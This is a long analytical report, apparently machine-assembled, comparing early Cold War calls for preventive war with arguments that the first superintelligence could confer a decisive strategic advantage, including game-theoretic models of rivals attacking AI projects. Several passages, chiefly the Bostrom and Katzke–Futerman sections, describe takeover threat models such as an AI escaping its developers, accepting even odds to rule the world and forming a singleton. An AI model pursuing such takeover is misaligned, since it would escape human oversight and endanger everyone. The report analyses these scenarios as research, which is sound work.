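# First-strike advantage, preventive war and decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence

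## The historical case: calls for preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1955

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some prominent people in the West argued that it should threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build their own. Some people now argue similarly that whoever first has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might dominate everyone else, so rivals may be tempted to strike before that happens. How useful is the early Cold War as a guide to superintelligence?

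This report takes the terms "preventive war" and "pre-emptive attack" from the nuclear debate. A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. An American attack on the Soviet Union in 1948 would have been preventive, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and was not about to attack the United States. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. An American bomber strike in 1955 would have been pre-emptive if it had been launched on a warning that Soviet bombers were preparing to take off. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, although pre-emption requires evidence about the next few hours or days and preventive war requires only a forecast about the coming years.

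First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first rather than being attacked first. It is large when each side keeps a few weapons in exposed places, because whoever attacks first can destroy the other's on the ground. In the extreme case, a disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. Second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, protects against this. The philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, writes that both sides acquired this capability in the late 1960s, and he credits missile submarines with much of the resulting stability. Before August 1949, the Soviet Union had no nuclear force for the United States to disarm.

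### What Russell proposed

The best-known advocate was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who had gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War. Three days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) argued in *The Atomic Bomb* for forcing a world government into existence. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that agreements not to use the bomb were pointless because nobody would keep them. Political scientists would now call this a commitment problem. He told her that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire founded on the bomb, could save the world, but added that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

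Seven weeks later he went some way towards advocating it. In the magazine *Cavalcade* he proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after being given time to reflect, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In later years he usually said he had favoured threats because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. But he wrote the *Cavalcade* article before that plan was proposed.

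By 1947 Russell favoured giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum, and he said in public that it would probably work. In one speech he called it "highly probable" that Moscow would give way if the rest of the world insisted on international control to the point of war. If Moscow refused, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short, because only one side would have atomic bombs. On 3 December he told the Royal Empire Society in London that an alliance could make Russia choose between joining and war, and that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. He was less hopeful in private, and had written to Albert Einstein on 24 November that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one.

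Russell's harshest statement was also private. Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. In his reply, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), Russell said that such inspection would amount to an act of war, and that he agreed with Marseille's assumptions. If war came, he expected a Soviet army to overrun Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover, and the educated population to die in labour camps. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without it. He also gave an argument for delay, which quotations from the letter tend to leave out. Professional strategists had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no bomb, and he thought that holding the existing lines in Germany and Italy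 would be "an immeasurable boon".

In November 1948, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School, Bertrand Russell listed three possible outcomes if "the present aggressive Russian policy" continued: war before the Russians had the bomb, a far bloodier war afterwards, or submission. He said the choice seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for atomic war. Russell spent years denying it, and in 1953 he called the story a Communist invention. In March 1959, John Freeman of the BBC asked him whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell said. He said he had wanted to put pressure on Moscow and had thought it would probably give way. Freeman asked whether he would have used the weapons if Moscow had not given way. Russell said he would have, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared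 to have your bluff called".

### Threat or call for war?

Scholars have argued about this record for decades. Lackey reads the *Cavalcade* article as "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Lackey argues that no government would accept this, so the ultimatum hardly made the call for war conditional.

Ray Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, replies by distinguishing three positions: urging war outright, urging war unless the Soviets accept controls while expecting them to accept, and urging the same ultimatum while expecting them to refuse. Perkins finds that Russell never took the first position, held the second in public from 1945 to 1947, and expressed the third only once, in the letter to Marseille. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*,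 goes further and argues that even the public ultimatum was not advocacy of preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, without wanting the execution. Blitz also points out that Russell consistently ranked an outcome without war first, even when he thought it unlikely.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, answers that what a person has resolved to do matters more than how likely they think the occasion is to arise. A killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a polka-dot dress is no less wicked for believing such dresses are rare. Lackey also argues that Stalin would have yielded only if he believed the threat, and that he would probably have believed it only if President Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. The policy was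 therefore either an ineffective bluff or a real commitment to mass killing.

The texts support Perkins and Blitz's point that Russell's public statements were nearly always conditional, and Lackey's account of what the policy would have meant for a government that adopted it. If Moscow had refused, the West would have started a war to stop a rival from arming, with no Soviet attack in prospect, which is a preventive war by the ordinary definition. Blitz can avoid applying the term to Russell only by setting aside the Marseille letter as private feeling and treating the 1959 interview as a muddle. Russell's answer to Freeman about using the weapons does not read as muddled. The fairest description is that Russell advocated threatening a preventive war, hoped not to fight it, and accepted that he might have to.

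Lackey reconstructs the utilitarian calculation behind the threat. A one-sided atomic war now is bad, but a two-sided one later would be far worse, so if those are the only choices, one should fight now. Fighting now is the lesser evil only if *C* is smaller than *p* × *D*, where *C* is the harm of war now, *D* is the harm of a later war in which both sides have bombs, and *p* is the probability of that later war. Russell set *p* high; in 1948 he wrote that he expected a war. In his public speeches he also set *C* low, predicting a short war, but in the letter to Marseille he wrote that Western Europe would lose its civilisation. The later war never came. That single outcome does not prove that *p* was small, but it does show that the calculation left out a third option, long coexistence between two armed blocs.

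### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory and worked on the atomic bomb, supposedly wanted to attack the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. He is reported to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow ..." and to have added that if the plan was for five o'clock, one o'clock would be better.

The line is poorly sourced. William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* made it widely known. Blitz traces Poundstone's source to a biography by Steve Heims, and Heims's source to an obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957). The obituary appeared on 25 February 1957, the month von Neumann died. It dates the remark to 1950 but names nobody who heard it. Blair had clearly talked to von Neumann's wife, friends and colleagues, and he states in his own voice that von Neumann was one of the few scientists to advocate preventive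 war. Von Neumann's general attitude is therefore reasonably well attested, but the exact words are second-hand at best. If he did say them in 1950, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb and the American nuclear monopoly was over.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, is sometimes wrongly listed as an advocate of preventive war. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard for decades, rejects the attribution outright. The written evidence for it is a 1944 letter in which Szilard told Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, that someone would have to control all deposits of the raw material, "if necessary by force". This proposal does not mention an attack on the Soviet Union.

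### The official debate

American officials discussed preventive war most openly in the late summer of 1950, two months into the Korean War. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should consider "instituting" a war of aggression for peace. Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force said he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman stopped official talk of preventive war.

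Time's *Background For War* (1950) argued that Anderson could not deliver the disarming first strike he promised. His "nests" were factories, and bombing them would not destroy the bombs the Soviets had already made and hidden. Nobody knew how many there were, but the magazine guessed more than 10 and fewer than 60, enough for dreadful retaliation. Meanwhile, the Red Army would take Western Europe, which would be worth more to Moscow than everything the Americans could destroy in Russia.

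Officials had already reached much the same view in secret. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of strategy that went to Truman in April 1950, considered war as one of four possible courses. It called the argument that free countries might mobilise only under the pressure of war a powerful one in the light of history. But it objected that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate and would leave it able to dominate most or all of Eurasia. It also raised the moral and political objections that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that allies would doubt its justice, and that a decent international order would be hard to build afterwards.

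NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but allowed pre-emption. The United States could strike if a Soviet blow was on its way or about to be delivered, and if possible before it landed. The document also said that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. It therefore rejected Russell's ultimatum as well as the bombing von Neumann had advocated.

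Preventive war came up again under Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953. In a memorandum that September to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, he reasoned that a permanent arms race might become too costly to bear and drive the country either to war or into dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the most favourable moment. But he dismissed preventive war at a press conference in August 1954, and in January 1955 he approved a statement of basic security policy that rejected it.

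### How much the monopoly was worth

Russell assumed the bomb would settle a war quickly. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the stockpile figures he did not have.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
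| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, with 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The official series is better, but on either count the Americans had very few bombs when Russell was urging his ultimatum. They also had trouble delivering them. Lackey notes that nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off in exercises in 1947, and that none completed its mission as planned in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio.

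The best contemporary estimate of what an atomic offensive would achieve comes from a committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, which reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test. The committee's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* examined the opening phase of the then-current war plan, Trojan, in which the United States would attack seventy Soviet cities over about thirty days, mainly with atomic bombs. It describes Trojan as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States, although Perkins cites Trojan as a plan for surprise attack. The officers assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, and another study was to judge how likely that was.

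Even so, they expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties. The attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. It would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and increase their will to fight. The ability of Soviet forces to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired". These predictions were plausible, since the Soviet Union had just won a war in which more than twenty million of its people died.

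Harmon's committee still expected the bomb to do serious damage to the Soviet oil industry. As fuel ran short, the army would lose its mobility and the air force would fly less. The committee called the advantages of early use "transcending" and wanted as many bombs as possible ready for delivery. A year later, *NSC 68* argued that the arsenal could make victory possible in a long war, and Russell told Marseille that he had no doubt America would win in the end. So there was broad agreement that the United States could eventually beat the Soviet Union, but it could not do so before the Red Army reached the Channel. The monopoly was a large advantage, but it was not decisive in the sense that Russell's public argument required, which was a quick victory with tolerable losses.

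### Why the United States held back

Four explanations have been proposed for why the United States did not start a preventive war: it had too few bombs, Soviet armies could reach Western Europe, there were moral and political objections, and intelligence was poor. The first two are enough to explain the decision during the American nuclear monopoly. The Harmon estimate was reason enough to decide against war, even without moral objections.

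Poor intelligence discouraged a preventive strike both before and after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Before the test, American leaders had little reason to strike early because they expected their monopoly to last. According to Lackey, many people accepted the prediction of General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* likewise notes that the monopoly ended far sooner than Washington had thought possible. After the test, a disarming strike was a gamble because nobody could say where the Soviet bombs were.

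A shortage of bombs can explain why the United States did not attack only in the early part of this period. The Department of Energy counts 841 weapons in 1952 and 2,422 in 1955, and the hydrogen bomb increased their combined yield almost sixtyfold over the same period. By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate, and the United States never had a large arsenal while the Soviet Union had none.

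Officials took the moral and political objections to preventive war seriously. *NSC 68* called them "no less weighty because they are imponderable", and the government punished a general for speaking as if they did not exist. But the military calculations always weighed against preventive war too, so nobody can tell from the record whether the objections would have prevented an attack if those calculations had favored one.

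Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of a decisive lead from superintelligence, treats the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent. The case shows that a state can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon and still be unable to win with it without heavy losses. It also shows that a state can hold such a weapon for years, hear respectable people urge its use, and decline. The case is less informative about a future monopolist, because Truman faced a rival that he could hurt but not quickly stop. A government whose AI could find and disable an opponent's forces with few losses of its own would lack three of Truman's four reasons for restraint. The fourth was never the only reason between 1945 and 1955, so the case can't show whether it would be enough by itself.

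## The argument that the first superintelligence would be decisive

The best-known argument that the first superintelligence could be decisive is in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. He calls the lead it would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The United States did not have such an advantage even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

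The advantage could belong to a state, a company or the AI itself. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) notes that the people who build an AI need not be the people who control it. A government might take over a company's project, and an AI that escaped its developers' control would pursue its own goals. Grace also points out that very capable AI might give nobody a decisive advantage. If a company sold copies worldwide, the copies together could out-produce humanity while working for thousands of different owners.

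### Head start and takeoff

Bostrom's reasoning depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one and how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will have superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. But if takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

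To estimate how far ahead the leading AI project would be, Bostrom looks at past technology races and finds that leaders were usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. If AI projects are spaced similarly, a takeoff of days or weeks would probably leave one project without a close competitor, a takeoff of decades probably would not, and a takeoff of intermediate length could have either result.

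A leader can win even if the takeoffs overlap, because progress may speed up towards the end. Suppose AI needs ten months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only two more to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts five months later will be seven months into its own takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence, three months short of the point where its progress accelerates.

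Bostrom then asks whether the winner would use its advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The American nuclear monopoly suggests that it might not, and he lists reasons human organisations hold back. States dislike large gambles, and people accept moral limits on what they will do to win. Organisations are often unsure whether a takeover would succeed, and conquest is expensive. Leaders also have to keep a coalition together, and its members may fear what their colleagues would do with absolute power.

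None of this would necessarily restrain a superintelligence. An AI built to get as much of something as possible might accept even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, a gamble almost any government would refuse. It might also have no scruples, judge its chances better than people can, and run as many copies that all want the same thing. Bostrom therefore thinks that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. His argument depends on the AI having such open-ended goals, which high intelligence does not guarantee. The argument also applies only partly to a state with an obedient AI. Such a state would have better information and could conquer more easily, but its leaders would keep whatever caution and scruples they had before.

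### From AI labour to military power

Better software does not defeat an army by itself. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, details the missing steps in a two-part 80,000 Hours podcast interview, starting with *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so at the $100 an hour that many American professionals earn, it would do nearly $1 million worth of work a year. Shulman estimates that a $30,000 chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain. If software could use that power as well as a skilled person does, the chip would pay for itself in 300 hours, creating an enormous incentive to make more.

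The next step is robots. Shulman thinks they are limited today mainly by a lack of good control software, which abundant AI labour could supply. Once robots can do manual work, the size of the human workforce no longer limits production, because factories can make the robots that build more factories. Growth then depends on how long the whole industrial system takes to copy itself, which Shulman thinks could fall to months. He points out that the best solar panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and that duckweed doubles in a couple of days.

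An industry that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Shulman argues that a country with such an industry could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. A rival one or two years behind might then lose its nuclear deterrent without either side suffering many casualties. Whether the interceptors and drones would work is a separate technical question.

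The leading country might not need to attack. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on oceans and other places that no state owns, and nobody owns the asteroids. In Shulman's scenario, a country with a year's head start could fill these places with its own machines. Rivals that later acquired the same technology might find nothing left to claim. The US nuclear monopoly offered no comparable advantage, since it ended when the Soviet Union built a bomb.

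Shulman expects this prospect to frighten rival blocs, but he thinks they could all prefer an agreement to a race with an uncertain winner, because each would probably hate being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant. He thinks they would have to prepare the agreement early. In the second part of the interview, he says it would be especially hard for rivals to trust the same AI if one country were well ahead. The weaker side could not check the leader's system, and the leader would be reluctant to hand over the source of its bargaining power. He ranks an international deal to control the pace first, then a race in which the leader has time to be careful, and a close race between companies last.

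Shulman thinks it more likely than not that a transition broadly like this will begin within twenty years. The weakest part of the argument is the speed of physical growth. Duckweed shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but duckweed does not need a supply chain for chips, missiles and machine tools. Other governments would also see the factories going up, because even with a doubling time of three months, a country would need two and a half years to grow its industry a thousandfold.

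### Could a few months be enough?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

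If AI improved itself quickly enough, he adds, "a lead of mere months" could be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The leader might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, even before it had built a large robot army. He thinks the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear deterrents, and gives much the same reasons as Shulman. Both accounts cite the Gulf War, mouse-sized drones and thousands of interceptors, so they should not count as two independent judgements.

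The Gulf War is also weak evidence for this last claim. It shows that a force with better weapons can destroy a large conventional army with very few losses of its own. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could miss some targets without risking nuclear retaliation. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could lose several cities if it missed even one submarine.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should secure its AI laboratories against Chinese spies, build its computing clusters at home, and have the laboratories work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The aim is a "healthy lead" of about two years, which would let the United States use some of that time for safety by slowing down at critical moments. He expects that with a lead of only two months, it would race ahead regardless. He rejects an early treaty because, if a lead of a few months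 is decisive, a country could gain a decisive advantage by cheating in secret. Cheating would have gained the United States or the Soviet Union little when they cut their arsenals in the 1980s, because each kept thousands of warheads.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. The deal has a commitment problem, because if superintelligence is as powerful as he says, nothing would force the United States to keep its promises after it had won. China would therefore have reason to act before the United States won, and Aschenbrenner admits he is worried about "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

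### What a lead is worth

Bostrom, Shulman and Aschenbrenner all rely on the same relation between time and capability. If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. A lead of the same number of months therefore gives a larger capability ratio when progress is faster.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's estimate from early 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months, which gives a real value for *D*. The table compares that doubling time with two hypothetical ones, 3.5 months and one month.

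| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.5 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 4,096 times |

With a three-month lead, the leader's AI can handle tasks 1.3 times as long as its rival's can at the early 2025 rate of progress, 1.8 times as long if progress is twice as fast, and eight times as long if task length doubles every month. These figures mostly describe software tasks, and being able to handle tasks eight times as long does not make the AI's owner eight times as strong militarily. Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could disarm a country.

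### Would rivals stay close?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. People who favour racing seem to assume that some level of capability gives its owner power over everyone below it, including a rival just one level down. But progress may be continuous, in which case an AI at level 30 might defeat a country whose AI is at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The objection is persuasive while doubling takes several months, since a lead by a factor of 1.3 or 1.8 looks more like one level than fifteen. It weakens as doubling times shorten, because a rival a few months behind can then be many levels behind.

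Military strength may also lag behind AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale adds that a new weapon may need physical experiments and may fail when an army first uses it. Such delays give the follower time to catch up in AI before the leader can exploit its lead.

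The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related objection in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else put together. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. This is a good argument against a small company taking over the world by surprise. It is weaker against a national project in the United States, because the country already produces about a quarter of the world's output and would need a far smaller jump.

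In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues against a broader version of this view, in which growth is continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and weaker powers form coalitions against the front-runner. Coalitions did help keep the industrial powers in check, but they had decades to form. A takeoff lasting a year or two might leave much less time for diplomacy.

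Followers can also copy the leader. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, would have the model itself. An easier method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Bostrom had argued that even a project that closely monitored the leader would need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers replied that a government with the leader's code could just run it. The government would also need enough chips, however, and it would have to keep stealing as the leader improved.

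The main reply to all these objections is that AI could take over AI research. Under the "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe, this would make any lead grow faster and faster until nobody could catch up. They cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up in later rounds.

This reply is partly right. If the follower automates its research three months after the leader, it will go through the same acceleration three months later, and the lead will stay at three months. The gap in capability will still grow, because each month of research will produce more progress. The lead will also lengthen in months if the leader has more chips to run its AI researchers on, or if it stops publishing and selling its best work. It will shrink if the follower can steal or distil that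 work faster than it could have made the same discoveries itself.

How far automation would widen leads is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. AI systems might escape this limit by finding more efficient training methods, and each new system could then help find better ones, but those gains might diminish too.

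Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could close the gap. In Situational Awareness, he noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed to be in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been released more than a year earlier. He expected American laboratories to keep their lead in algorithms only if they stopped Chinese spies from stealing those algorithms.

Even if a lead became very large, the country holding it might not benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very fast progress also makes it more likely that people will lose control of their AI, in which case the decisive advantage would belong to the AI or to nobody.

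Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no country's interest, and illustrate this with a two-player game. In the version that favours racing, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. But a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so with these payoffs racing is never the worse choice, and it is the better one if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a country that holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. They support this claim by arguing that, as of 2025, China was not in a race to AGI and that American racing could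 provoke one.

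## Models and expert judgements: would a rival attack first?

A country that expects to lose a race for superintelligence could attack the leader's AI project while it could still win a war, or at least survive one. Political scientists' standard analysis of this choice goes back to James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War".

Fearon asked why states fight wars that destroy things both sides value. If they roughly agree on how a war would end, they could divide whatever they are quarrelling over along the same lines and avoid the destruction. One reason they sometimes fight anyway is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer fair terms today, but nobody can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand better ones.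 Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances of winning are good.

Robert Powell developed the point in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of how a shift in power can cause bargaining to end in war even when both sides have complete information. The shift has to be large and fast compared with the losses from fighting, because a slow one gives the rising state time to compensate its rival along the way.

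### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of five periods, and a war now would settle which state holds it for all five. One state is in decline and would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. War would reduce its payoff by 0.1 in each period, so its expected payoff from fighting now is 5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 3.0.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at the new odds, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a period. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the declining state attacks. Both would do better under an agreement that gave the declining state 0.65 in every period, but both know that the rising state would have reason to break it in the second period.

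With AI, nobody knows whether the shift in power will come. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the declining state keeps 0.6 a period, which is what it could get by fighting at today's odds. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 4 × (0.2*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)), or 3.4 − 1.6*s*. This is less than 3.0 when *s* is above 0.25, so if war does little damage, the state will attack even when the chance of decline is only slightly above one in four.

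If nuclear weapons raise the losses from war to 0.9 a period, fighting is worth 5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −1.0, and the state now does better to wait even if it gets nothing after the first period. It attacks only if it thinks being dominated is much worse than getting nothing. Domination would have to be worth less than −0.5 a period, because at −0.5 waiting is worth 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = −1.0, the same as fighting. A government might therefore attack if it expected its country to be destroyed, but would hold back if it expected only to lose some influence.

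### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a US race for superintelligence would also lead a rival to attack. They say racing makes sense only if the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. The AI would have to neutralise nuclear deterrents, and its capabilities would have to jump too quickly for others to match. A Chinese government that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, although it would be preventive.

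They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving the project to a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy.

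Winning the race would also be dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army if people lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if the AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. Such an AI would have to be far ahead of every other advanced AI as well as every army, which suggests very rapid progress and little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the AI would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country.

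Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against racing, but with their payoffs racing is never the worse choice. The two games differ mainly in how much worse racing alone is than holding back together, and neither paper measures this.

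A different example in *The Manhattan Trap* favours racing. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its AI if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence. The example leaves out the risk of war. If building superintelligence also raised that risk by more than ten percentage points, and the war would be equally bad, the United States should not build it.

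Other models' results also depend on their assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest, but finds that the room for one currently appears limited. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race and finds they could make cooperation possible.

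### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash of RAND think war is unlikely (*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They say the risk depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the various preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Jack Clark, *Import AI 430*, 2025). Leaders who expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage are the most likely to attack.

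The worked example assumes that war settles the dispute for good, which is generous about how well an attack would work. Bombing data centres might only delay the shift, since the victim could rebuild them. If the delay lasted a single period, the declining state would keep 0.6 in that period instead of 0.2, so the attack would be worthwhile only if its total cost was below 0.4.

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the logic of the commitment problem. A state that is behind would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival based on a forecast, whereas a state that already had AGI might be able to use it to make the attack easier and more effective. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did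 not attack the Soviet Union, but its bombs could not have won a war quickly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as running computers. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

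Clark points out that if governments' disbelief is part of what prevents an attack, warning them about superintelligence could make one more likely. He expects most people to answer that keeping policymakers uninformed is crazy, but he does not think this settles the matter. Burdette and Demelash suggest a more practical way to reduce the danger, which is to spread data centres out, harden them and build spares, so that an attack would achieve less.

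### Deterrence by sabotage

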